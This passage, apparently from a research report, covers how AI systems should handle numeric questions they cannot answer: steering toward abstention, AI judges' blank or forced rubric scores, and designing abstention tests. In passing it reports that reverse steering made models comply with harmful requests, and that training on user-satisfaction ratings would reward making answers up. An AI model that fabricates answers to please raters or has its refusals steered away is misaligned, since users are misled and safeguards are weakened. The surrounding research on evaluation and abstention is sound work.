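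The models also abstained on 78 to 100 percent of answerable questions that they had previously answered. In small talk, where there is nothing to abstain from, the abstention rate rose from 8–14 percent to 64–90 percent. The steered Llama model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Qwen model said the question had a false premise and that no one had, although Cleopatra did.

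Steering at this strength adds the same push to every question, so it doesn't determine which answers to withhold. A builder could use a probe to decide when to steer, but it would then be simpler to have the software withhold the answer.

Steering also doesn't reliably keep a number out of the reply. The AI judge in this study counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed doubt or rejected the premise, even if it also gave an answer. On the three sets used to find the direction, the steered Qwen model abstained 88 percent of the time by this count, but more than two thirds of those replies also gave an answer. Steering the models in the opposite direction made them comply with many harmful requests that they normally refuse, so anyone who uses steering to change abstention needs to retest the model's refusals.

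### Applying these methods to numbers

Moon and Zhang and colleagues used only short factual questions, which a grader can mark right or wrong. The studies of missing information used questions that are closer to requests for numbers. Li and Gu's training problem involves finding a price, and many of Tsvilodub and colleagues' test questions are school maths problems with one quantity removed, much like the question from the dog's owner. Lim and colleagues and Gourabathina and colleagues also included maths problems that can't be solved. In all of these, the number is either exactly determined or missing. None of the studies covers ratings out of ten, probabilities of future events, or estimates that are useful even when slightly off.

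The labelled-data method can also be used for estimates, because it doesn't need answers to be simply right or wrong. If a system estimates journey times, the builder could ask it about each journey several times, use the spread of the replies as the signal, and record the squared error of their average once the real time is known. The builder can then group the journeys by spread and find the typical squared error in each group. The system can withhold an estimate when the spread of its replies falls in a group whose typical squared error exceeds the penalty for giving no number.

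Probabilities need a different signal, such as how many independent sources the system found. The builder can group forecasts by that signal and record the Brier score for each group. The labels take longer to collect because every event has to resolve first. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was good, so each group needs many more events than a group of questions with known answers would need questions.

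## Leaving a score blank when an AI system rates things

Developers use language models to score chatbot replies, essays and whole conversations, either to compare systems or to reward them during training. A language model used this way is called an *AI judge*. It works from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a scale for each, and the software that collects the scores is often set up for one score per criterion. If the judge can't leave a score blank, it gives one even when the criterion doesn't fit the item.

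### Criteria that don't fit the item

One criterion researchers use for chatbots is "The system is able to recover from errors that it makes." It doesn't apply to a conversation in which the system made no errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave AI judges 25 conversations that crowd workers had already rated on this criterion. The workers answered "N/A" in 29 of their 125 ratings, usually with a note that the system had made no error. The judges chose "Cannot assess / not applicable" far more often for this criterion than for any other.

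| Judge | Blanks on error recovery (25 conversations) | Blanks on all other criteria in the seven sets with graded scales |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 17 | 11 |
| Perplexity's Decider | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 | 10 |

Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, mostly abstained on the same conversations as the crowd workers. It abstained on all seven that at least two workers had marked N/A, on seven of the eight with one such mark, and on three of the ten with none. It answered "No" for the other eight, and the human label was "Somewhat" or "Yes" every time. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that this is because the label averages ratings only from workers who gave one, and those workers probably saw an error and judged how the system dealt with it.

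The researchers also ran Jev on a form with no blank option, so it had to score all 25 conversations. Across the nine graded criteria, it matched the human label on 116 of 225 ratings. The published comparison of the two versions implies that all 116 matches were among the 208 ratings that both versions scored, so none of the 17 forced scores matched the label. The labels for those conversations are doubtful, since some workers thought there was nothing to rate, but forced scores that match nobody's rating have little value.

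Human raters have the same problem when their form doesn't let them leave a score blank. In HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot replies, annotators had to rate every reply for factual correctness. Jev left that rating blank for eight replies, most of which had few facts to check, such as "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." Human annotators gave six of the eight the top score, which means "all pertinent facts are included". A developer who averages these ratings will count polite replies as evidence that a model is accurate. Jev was wrong to leave at least one of the eight blank, because the reply named breweries in a town in Arkansas, which anyone could have checked.

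Offering a blank doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. On two other sets, of chemistry answers and health advice, the option was "cannot assess", defined as "Insufficient evidence to determine either way (use rarely)". No judge chose it for any of the 1,225 ratings. The instruction to use it rarely may explain this, or the judges may have had little reason to abstain because those sets asked only whether specific content was present, but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

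### Items that several scores fit

Sometimes more than one score is reasonable, which researchers call *rating indeterminacy*. Whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, for example, may depend on who reads it, and a careful rater might accept either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares *forced choice* rating, where the rater picks one option, with *response set* rating, where the rater picks every reasonable option.

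Suppose 100 people rate two comments. For the first, 50 are sure it is toxic and 50 are sure it isn't. For the second, all 100 think either answer is reasonable, and half pick "toxic" when they have to choose one. Under forced choice, both comments get 50 percent. If raters instead give a response set, meaning every answer they think is reasonable, 50 people accept "toxic" for the first comment and all 100 accept it for the second. Guerdan and colleagues proved that even if raters make no mistakes, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the form has an option for every combination. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "Maybe" and tell raters to pick it whenever both answers are reasonable.

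The lost information matters when a developer uses human ratings to choose an AI judge. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 40 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly not, and 20 could be either. People who have to choose call the 20 unclear comments "not toxic". Judge A sorts the comments into the same three groups as people do, but when it has to choose, it calls the unclear ones "toxic", so it agrees with people on 80 comments. Judge B gets 10 of the clear comments wrong but calls the unclear ones "not toxic", so it agrees on 90. Developers usually choose the judge that agrees with people most often, which here is Judge B. If the developer instead counts how often a judge gives an answer that people consider reasonable, Judge A scores 100 and Judge B scores 90.

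In a case study with five models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual test could pick a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the best one. They measured performance as the share of comments on which a judge and human raters would make the same decision about removal. Because the comments came from Civil Comments, a public dataset that recorded only forced choices, the researchers had to assume how many of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

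| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge picked by the usual test | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The 34 percent gap appears at an assumed share of 30 percent. At shares of 20 percent or less, the usual test picked the best judge. At 0 percent, one of the alternative measures, which compares response sets directly, picked a judge that made the same decision as people only 6 percent of the time. The case study therefore shows that the choice of judge can depend on a fact about the raters that the form never recorded, not that one formula is always better. The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a worst gap of 31 percent.

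Collecting the missing fact may also save money. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form without this ambiguity was as useful for choosing a judge as three per item on a form with it.

"Maybe" can't replace "not applicable" because it means the rater would accept several answers. When a rater looks for error recovery in a conversation that has no errors, no answer is acceptable.

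### Why a forced score looks like any other

If an AI judge is forced to score a reply that the criterion doesn't fit, a developer probably won't be able to spot that score afterwards. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate replies to 5,000 prompts, and scores bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the strongest judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to the replies that the dataset marked as worse, so a forced score of 7 would look like an ordinary one.

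Repeating the question doesn't show which scores were forced either, because ordinary scores also vary. Girrbach and colleagues asked AI judges for each score ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and some gave it only 40 to 50 percent of the time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) also found low consistency between runs, with scores "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

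Scores also vary with the choice of scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Of these scores, 14.2 percent differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7 percent by more than 20. Unusual scales had the largest effect, with one from 0.74 to 1.48 moving 24 percent of scores by more than 10 points. But changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 also moved 20 percent of the scores for how well answers followed instructions by that much. Some of these differences may come from the variation between runs that Girrbach and colleagues measured.

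Averaging repeated scores, or averaging the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, makes the result steadier. This is useful when the criterion applies to the item being rated, and the variance rule for withholding a rating can use the spread of the scores. But averaging also produces a steadier number when the criterion doesn't apply and the item has no meaningful score.

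### What survey researchers learned about "no opinion"

In a well-known experiment on forced survey answers, the political scientist George Bishop asked people about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which never existed. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, an online account of the work, about a third gave an opinion, but at most 10 percent did when the question offered "no opinion" as a choice.

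Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, repeated the exercise with three invented issues and different forms of the question. They concluded that people answer largely because of pressure from how interviewers word the question and handle "don't know" answers. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public, like some Americans, would evaluate policy issues that don't exist.

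In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) concluded that offering a "no opinion" box may not improve survey data and may lose some real opinions. They analysed nine experiments in three household surveys to test whether the box removes empty answers or invites people to *satisfice*, which means to do just enough to get through the survey. The box was most popular among people who had the least education or put in the least effort, and people chose it more often late in the survey and when they answered in secret. Leaving it out did not make the recorded opinions less consistent over time.

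That conclusion became conventional wisdom, according to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), which argues that it is time to reassess it.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Nobody can have a real opinion about an invented law's merits, so a blank answer loses no information. But people may well have an opinion about a real policy and not bother to work it out. For AI judges, this suggests that "not applicable" is fairly safe to offer, but a judge might use "cannot assess" to avoid a hard case it could have scored.

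There is little sign so far that AI judges leave scores blank to avoid difficult ratings. Jev left under 1 percent of its graded ratings blank, and the three language models in the same study left about as many or fewer. However, their instructions warned them not to abstain when they were uncertain but had some evidence, and a judge whose training rewarded abstention might behave differently.

Survey research also shows why one blank box isn't enough. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* cites work by Krosnick and Fabrigar that lists reasons other than ignorance for choosing "don't know". People may have mixed feelings, be neutral, fail to understand the question, be unsure what the points on the scale mean, or want to save effort. An analyst can't separate these reasons later if they are all recorded as "don't know".

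### Judges that refuse to score

An AI judge can also leave a score blank because a safety filter stops it. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a case from the development of a small Portuguese language model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They used Claude to score replies to a set of test questions, six of which concerned safety. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the reply said. Claude's interface returns a refusal as a normal response with a special marker, not as an error, so the scoring program continued and averaged the scores for the other four safety questions.

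Nothing in the results showed that two questions were missing. Menezes and colleagues searched their old files and found the same gap in all eight earlier reports that used this test. They fixed it by printing the number of scored questions beside each average and counting the judge's refusals for each model.

Recording a missing score as a bad one is a mistake. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, DeepSeek returned an empty response for three yes-or-no ratings, and the software recorded each as a failure to meet the criterion. Three ratings out of 1,225 hardly affect the result, but if a network outage left many ratings empty, the same rule could give a good system a very low score.

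### A form with separate fields

These cases suggest using a form with separate questions about applicability, evidence and quality. None of the studies tested the whole procedure, so a developer should first try it on items with known answers.

1. Ask whether the criterion applies, in words that don't presuppose that it does. For error recovery, the question is "Did the system make an error?" If it didn't, record "not applicable" and ask for no score.
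2. If the criterion applies, ask whether the item contains what the judge needs. If the transcript stops just after the error, record "cannot assess" and note what is missing.
3. Otherwise, ask for a score. Where opinions could reasonably differ, ask for every score that is defensible, and collect human ratings the same way.
4. Have the software record refusals, empty responses and timeouts in a field of its own. The judge can't fill in this field, because it may not have responded at all.
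5. Publish the count for each field next to the average, for every criterion and every system.

The judge needs a short definition of each type of blank, with an example. "Use rarely" is a poor instruction for "not applicable", because the right number of blanks depends on the items. If 90 of 100 conversations contain no error, a score that applies only to errors should be blank for those 90.

A person should also check samples of the blanks and the scores, because the first two steps require the judge to notice when something is missing. The judges in Madiraju's tests passed most solutions that lacked a required step.

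### Averaging scores when some are blank

Suppose an AI judge rates 100 items from 1 to 10. It scores 80 of them, with an average of 7, and leaves 20 blank. The 80 scores add up to 560.

If the criterion doesn't apply to the 20 unscored items, no scores are missing. The average is 560 ÷ 80 = 7, and the developer should report that it covers only the 80 items to which the criterion applies.

If the criterion applies to the 20 unscored items but the judge couldn't assess them, their true scores exist but are unknown. The other 80 scores total 560. If all 20 items deserve a 1, the average for the full set is (560 + 20) ÷ 100 = 5.8. If they all deserve a 10, it is (560 + 200) ÷ 100 = 7.6. The full average lies within this range, whose width is the share of missing scores times the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores, here 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

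| Treatment of the 20 blanks | Average | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 7.0 for 80 items | The criterion doesn't fit the 20 |
| Could not be assessed | 5.8 to 7.6 for 100 items | Nothing about the 20 except the scale |
| Ignored, but reported as the average for all 100 | 7.0 | The 20 are as good as the rest |
| Filled in with the midpoint, 5.5 | 6.7 | The 20 are average for the scale |
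| Filled in with zero | 5.6 | A score that the scale doesn't allow |

Counting blanks as zero on a scale from 1 to 10 gives an average below the lowest possible one. In this example, 80 items have scores totaling 560 and 20 are blank. If 12 of the blanks are "not applicable" and 8 are "cannot assess", only 88 items count. The 8 unassessed items would add between 8 and 80 points, so the average lies between 568 ÷ 88 and 640 ÷ 88, or about 6.5 and 7.3. The developer couldn't have calculated this range if both kinds of blank had been recorded the same way.

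A refusal to score an item should count as a missing score, because the item still deserves a score. Claude scored four of six safety questions and refused the other two. On the four it scored, the Manacá model averaged 9.00 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Depending on the two missing scores, Manacá's average over all six could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3, and Tucano2-qwen's from 6.8 to 9.8. The comparison on the four questions is fair, but it doesn't show which model is better on all six.

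A developer can narrow such a range by having people score some of the blanks. If they score a random 10 of the 20 unassessed items and the average is 4, the estimate for the full set is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4. Assuming that the blanks resemble the scored items is much riskier, because a flaw that makes an item bad, such as garbled text, may also prevent the judge from assessing it.

Dropping items that are not applicable can also mislead a developer who is comparing two systems. Suppose one chatbot makes errors in 10 of 100 conversations and recovers in 5, while another makes errors in 50 of 100 and recovers in 30. The second has the better recovery rate, 60 percent against 50, but it leaves an uncorrected error in 20 conversations, and the first does so in only 5. To see which chatbot is better to use, a reader also needs the number of conversations that had no error to recover from, 90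 for the first and 50 for the second.

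## What to say in place of the number

An AI judge can leave a field on a form blank, but a person who asks a question needs a reply. "I don't know" is often the wrong reply. Someone who asks for a paragraph's fiduciary intensity and gets that answer could reasonably assume that a lawyer could supply the score.

### Choosing a reply

The best reply depends on why the system has no number to give.

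| Problem | Reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The thing or property doesn't exist, but a similar question has an answer | Correct the premise and answer the similar question | "Fiduciary intensity isn't a real measure. For clarity, I'd give the paragraph 6 out of 10." |
| The event never happened, and no similar question would help | Correct the premise | "She didn't resign, so there is no date." |
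| The premise is doubtful, but the number would follow if it were true | Give the chance that it is true, and the number if it is | "There's about a 5 percent chance that this report exists. If it does, I'd expect a 7." |
| The user left out something they know | Ask for it | "Which Springfield do you mean?" |
| The evidence excludes some answers but doesn't pick one | Give a range and explain it | "One to three hours, depending on traffic." |
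| The evidence settles nothing, but other evidence could | Say what would settle it | "I found one archived page. I'd need to read some of the site's articles to rate it." |
| The system has nothing useful to add | Say only "I don't know" | A stranger's birthday |

Answering a similar question helps only if the user can see that the question has changed. If a user asks for a fiduciary intensity score and the system rates clarity instead, a reply of "6 out of 10" that isn't labeled "clarity" will look like the score the user asked for.

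A correction should be only as firm as the evidence for it. A manufacturer's full product list is good grounds for saying a product doesn't exist, but a search that found nothing supports only "I couldn't find it". The weaker wording also does less harm if the premise turns out to be correct, which would often happen even with Wagner's probe.

A system that withholds a number only because an error would do serious harm shouldn't say it doesn't know the number. "I'm not sure enough of the dose for you to rely on it, but the label should give it" is accurate and sends the user to a better source.

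### A score for headphones that don't exist

Suppose an imaginary company called Corvane sells two models of headphones, the H2 and the H3. A user asks for a score out of ten for the battery life of the H4. A bad answer might read:

> The Corvane H4 scores 7 out of 10 for battery life. It lasts a full working day, but noise cancelling will shorten that. I can't verify every specification.

A reader would conclude that the H4 is on sale and lasts a working day, and that any doubt concerns the details. The last sentence makes the answer look careful without casting doubt on whether the headphones exist. A better answer is:

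> Corvane doesn't make an H4. Its website lists only the H2 and the H3. I'd give the H3 7 out of 10 for battery life, because three reviewers got between 28 and 31 hours from it. If you've seen an H4 for sale, could you send me the listing? It could be a new model or a fake.

The reader now knows that the 7 belongs to the H3, and can correct the system if its information is out of date. If the system couldn't open the company's website, it should begin with "I couldn't find a Corvane H4, and I couldn't check the company's own list." That rightly leaves the reader unsure whether the H4 exists.

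A conditional score for the H4 would add little, because nobody can buy it. The score would be more useful if Corvane had announced the H4 but not yet released it.

### A dose without the weight

The owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and who doesn't mention the dog's weight, might get this answer:

> Most dogs would need about 100 milligrams, but the right dose depends on her weight, so please check with your vet.

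A dose of 100 milligrams is right for a 20-kilogram dog but twice the prescribed dose for a 10-kilogram one. The owner will probably believe that 100 milligrams is roughly right and that the vet would only adjust it slightly.

A range would be no better. "50 to 150 milligrams" covers dogs from 10 to 30 kilograms, and an owner who splits the difference is back at 100. The system should ask for the weight instead:

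> I can't work out the dose until I know her weight. What does she weigh, and is that in kilograms or pounds? The prescription is for 5 milligrams per kilogram, so I'll multiply her weight in kilograms by 5. If the pharmacy label gives a total dose that doesn't match my figure, you should call the vet before giving her any.

The owner learns that the dose depends entirely on the weight, and the reply contains no total dose to use by mistake. The question about units matters too, because a 22-pound dog weighs 10 kilograms and needs 50 milligrams under this prescription, but a system that read 22 as kilograms would give 110 milligrams.

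If nobody is there to answer the question, for example when records are being prepared overnight, the system can return the formula and leave the dose blank.

### Numbers that lose their caveats

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which caveats such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a language model. But the caveat is lost if a reader passes only the number to a colleague, or if a program extracts only the number from the reply.

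Builders can make a number less likely to be quoted without its condition by putting both in one short sentence, such as "If the report exists, about 7", instead of adding a warning two sentences later. In structured output, they should leave the ordinary score field empty and put the 7 in a separate field with a name such as "score if the report exists".

Ranges can lose information too, because a reader who needs a single number may take the midpoint. Sometimes the midpoint is a value the system has already ruled out, such as 5.5 for the website that deserved either a 2 or a 9. The system should then give both ratings and say what the right one depends on, such as who runs the site.

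A system that gives a wide range to be safe can say so, which is better than narrowing the range without evidence to look more expert. A wider interval is more likely to contain the true value, but Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, found that people perceive wide intervals as less certain.

### How the climate panel chooses between numbers and words

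The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has rules for when its authors should give a number. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. *Likelihood* is a probability, which authors can give as a figure or as a term such as "likely", meaning 66 to 100 percent. *Confidence* runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how good the evidence is and how far the evidence and the experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading a confidence level as a probability.

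| What the authors know about a quantity | What they give |
|---|---|
| Very little, or it can't be measured | A description of the evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| Whether it is positive or negative, but not its size | A confidence level if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | A confidence level if possible |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise only a confidence level |
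| A probability | The likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | Percentiles or a graph, for which confidence should be high or very high |

When confidence is high or very high, authors don't have to state it next to a probability, so readers can take a probability with no confidence level as a sign of good evidence. This partly answers the complaint that a bare 50 percent can mean either a fair coin or total ignorance. Under the guidance, authors must not use the panel's term for 33 to 66 percent, "about as likely as not", to express a lack of knowledge. They could use it for a fair coin, but not for the next object out of the stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish.

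The rows between "very little" and "a probability" are useful for AI systems because they allow partial answers. Suppose a town planner asks by what percentage a new bypass will cut traffic on the high street. The system may have good evidence that traffic will fall but little idea how much. It can withhold the percentage and still give the planner useful information by saying, "Traffic will almost certainly fall, but I can't say by how much."

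An AI system would need its own way to judge agreement, because it may have only search results, whereas the panel has teams of experts who can discuss the evidence. The guidance says that evidence is generally most robust when it comes from several independent lines, so ten web pages that repeat one press release should count as one source.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the panel had not updated the rules since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied them inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear. The rules still appear to be in force. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first physical science draft of its next assessment for August to October 2026.

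### What readers think the words mean

Most readers of IPCC reports don't know that "very likely" means at least 90 percent, though the reports' authors may. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group had the IPCC's conversion table, and the other saw the range next to the term in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

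| Term | Panel's meaning | Estimates that fit, with a separate table | Estimates that fit, with the range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

People in every sample read the terms as closer to 50 percent than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" in the sentence about heat waves to mean around 70 percent. Putting the range beside the term about doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms, but most readings of all four terms were still wrong. Budescu recommended always giving the range and changing the definitions to match ordinary usage.

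Two phrases can convey nearly the same probability and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 people in the UK read forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Their average probability estimates were 24 percent for "unlikely" and 19 percent for "a small possibility". But 48 percent of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility". When asked to complete a forecast of sea-level rise, 60 percent chose a value that no model had produced if the forecast said "unlikely", compared with 11 percent if it said "a small possibility". In another experiment, people inferred more agreement among scientists from a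 range of 10 to 33 percent than from "unlikely".

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises research showing that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "A slight chance" of death may therefore sound more probable than "a slight chance" of a rash.

These findings favour numbers, but a language model may be worse at expressing doubt in numbers than in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty 14 percent of the time in words, 27 percent when it could abstain, and 80 percent when it had to give a numerical rating. A builder can avoid this problem by having software calculate the probability from a signal recalibrated on labelled questions and print it next to the word.

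### How people react to a missing answer

Users dislike missing answers, even when the alternative is a false one. Nahar and colleagues showed 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared AI answers to each of 599 people in the United States. Half of the answers were true and half were false. For most participants, the researchers replaced two or four of the answers with a statement that the AI was unable to answer. Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then missing ones, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

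A developer who trains a model on satisfaction ratings like these would reward it for making things up.

Some participants also saw a reason for the missing answer, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. When two answers were missing, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the missing answers from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were missing, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the reasons to questions that had known answers, so the improvement didn't depend on the reasons being true. A builder should therefore have the software check that a reason is true before the system gives it. For example, the system should mention conflicting sources only if its search found some.

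Withholding some answers didn't make participants think the remaining ones were more accurate. The participants were right, because half of those answers were still false. A system that mostly withholds false answers might earn more trust, but this experiment couldn't test that.

Satisfaction with an answer is a poor guide to whether it helps. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered, or declined to answer, questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3 percent.

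In another of the experiments, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Money did little to make people more cautious. When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10, people with AI still declined only 2 percent of the questions and got 17 percent right. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, when declining would have cost them nothing.

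These results show that a wrong number can be worse for a user than no number, even when the user is free to ignore it. The researchers picked the questions to make the AI fail, so the results don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

People who consider themselves experts may welcome a system that sometimes withholds advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input would help, and saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

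Among the about 30 percent who rated their own financial skills highest, the switching rate was 53 percent in the group with missing advice and 38 percent in the other group. Among everyone else, the rates were 68 percent and 73 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgment.

The experts who always got advice may instead have become less receptive because the AI needlessly contradicted them. Where the other group saw "No advice available", the AI told these experts to choose another good option, even if they had already chosen a good one, so switching did not always improve their choice.

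A missing number can also hide useful knowledge. If a system replies "I can't rate this site", the user doesn't learn which scores it could rule out. *Learning from AVA* (2026) interviewed people who used an AI assistant for policy and development research. Participants generally preferred "I don't know" to speculation in high-stakes work, but some found such replies an obstacle, and one said they would switch to Google if they got them too often. Participants suggested that the assistant help them reword the question or direct them to another source.

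What the system says in place of the number should be short. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research showing that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer whether or not it is right. For the website, the system could say "Probably between 3 and 6, because two of the five articles I checked had serious errors", and offer to check more.

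## Testing whether a system withholds at the right times

A system can avoid giving wrong numbers by never giving any, so a test has to include both questions the system should answer with a number and questions it shouldn't. The mix also affects what share of the system's challenges are right.

### Half the challenges can be wrong

Suppose users ask a system 1,000 questions, 100 of which are void. The system challenges 90 percent of the void questions and 10 percent of the 900 sound ones. That makes 90 correct challenges and 90 false ones, so half of its challenges are wrong.

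An evaluator who tested the same system on 500 void and 500 sound questions would count 450 correct challenges and 50 false ones, and could truthfully report that 90 percent of the challenges were right. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also uses test sets that are half answerable and half unanswerable, and reports precision, the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. This is fair for comparing models, but precision will be lower for users who ask mostly sound questions.

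Two more measures depend on what the system does with the questions it doesn't challenge. Suppose it replies "I don't know" to 110 of the 810 sound ones and answers the other 700, getting 630 right. It also answers all 10 void ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 710 answers ÷ 1,000 questions | 71% |
| Error rate among answers | (70 wrong answers + 10 answers to void questions) ÷ 710 | 11% |
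| Void questions caught | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Sound questions challenged | 90 ÷ 900 | 10% |
| Challenges that are false | 90 ÷ 180 | 50% |

The share of void questions a system catches and the share of sound questions it challenges don't depend on the mix of void and sound questions. An evaluator can measure both shares on a balanced test, then calculate how many challenges would be false for the mix that users ask.

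For 90 percent of its challenges to be right in this example, the system could challenge only 10 of the 900 sound questions, or about 1 percent. A small test can't establish a rate that low. If a system challenges none of 100 sound questions, its true rate of false challenges could still be almost 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. It would have to challenge none of about 300 sound questions to show that the rate is below about 1 percent.

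A single combined score can hide poor judgment. On a test where half the questions are void, a program that abstains on everything gets an F1 score of 0.67, because it catches every void question and half of its abstentions are right.

### Questions that differ in one respect

If the void questions look different from the sound ones, a system can pass the test by recognising the style. The best protection is to write them in pairs from the same source. An evaluator with a company's annual report could use pairs like these:

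| What changes | Sound question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| The thing doesn't exist | What was the Canadian division's revenue? | What was the Norwegian division's revenue? (There isn't one.) |
| The event never happened | How many days did the 2023 strike last? | How many days did the 2024 strike last? (There wasn't one.) |
| The measure doesn't exist | Score the report's clarity out of ten. | Score the report's fiduciary intensity out of ten. |
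| The source omits a fact | What was the revenue per employee? | The same question, after deleting the number of employees |
| Nobody knows | What was the revenue in 2024? | What will the revenue be in 2040? |

All of these ask for numbers, so an evaluator should add some requests for names and dates. A system may handle "Who runs the Norwegian division?" better than a request for the division's revenue. The test should include both deleted facts and invented ones, since Madiraju's models treated an invented price as if it settled the problem.

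Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, matched 1,188 answerable and unanswerable questions by length and meaning. For example, they paired "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" But they took many of the answerable questions from other datasets, so the two groups may still differ in style. Training a classifier on the words alone, as Wagner did, would show how well the wording predicts whether a question is answerable.

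How an evaluator removes a fact also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues made some maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A question like "How many apples does she have left?" with no story before it is easy to recognise as unanswerable. In a rerun of their test by Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91 percent of one set of these stripped problems, but on only 57 percent of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, another maths set, whose makers altered existing problems. The maths problems that Tsvilodub and colleagues used are a better example to follow, because each lacks just one quantity.

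Mathematics and code also provide questions that indisputably have no answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used examples such as cot(−540°), which is undefined but which a model may report as 0. The similar expression cot(−585°) does have a value, −1. Du and Hu warn against pooling such questions with questions based on false premises about the world or questions about facts missing from a passage, because models may fail on these types for different reasons.

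Some void questions should come from real mistakes. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, takes its flawed problems from submissions rejected during quality control. The mathematicians who wrote them believed they were sound, so the flaws are less likely to look planted.

### Geographical questions from one set of templates

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories. Software generates questions with true and false premises from the same templates. It fills a template with real places, then queries a database for the answer. If the query finds that the relation in the question doesn't hold, for example because a region has no place of the requested type, the question becomes a false-premise question. There are 3,589 of these, or 7.8 percent. Böckling and colleagues set no target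 for that share, so it reflects how often the relations don't hold on the map.

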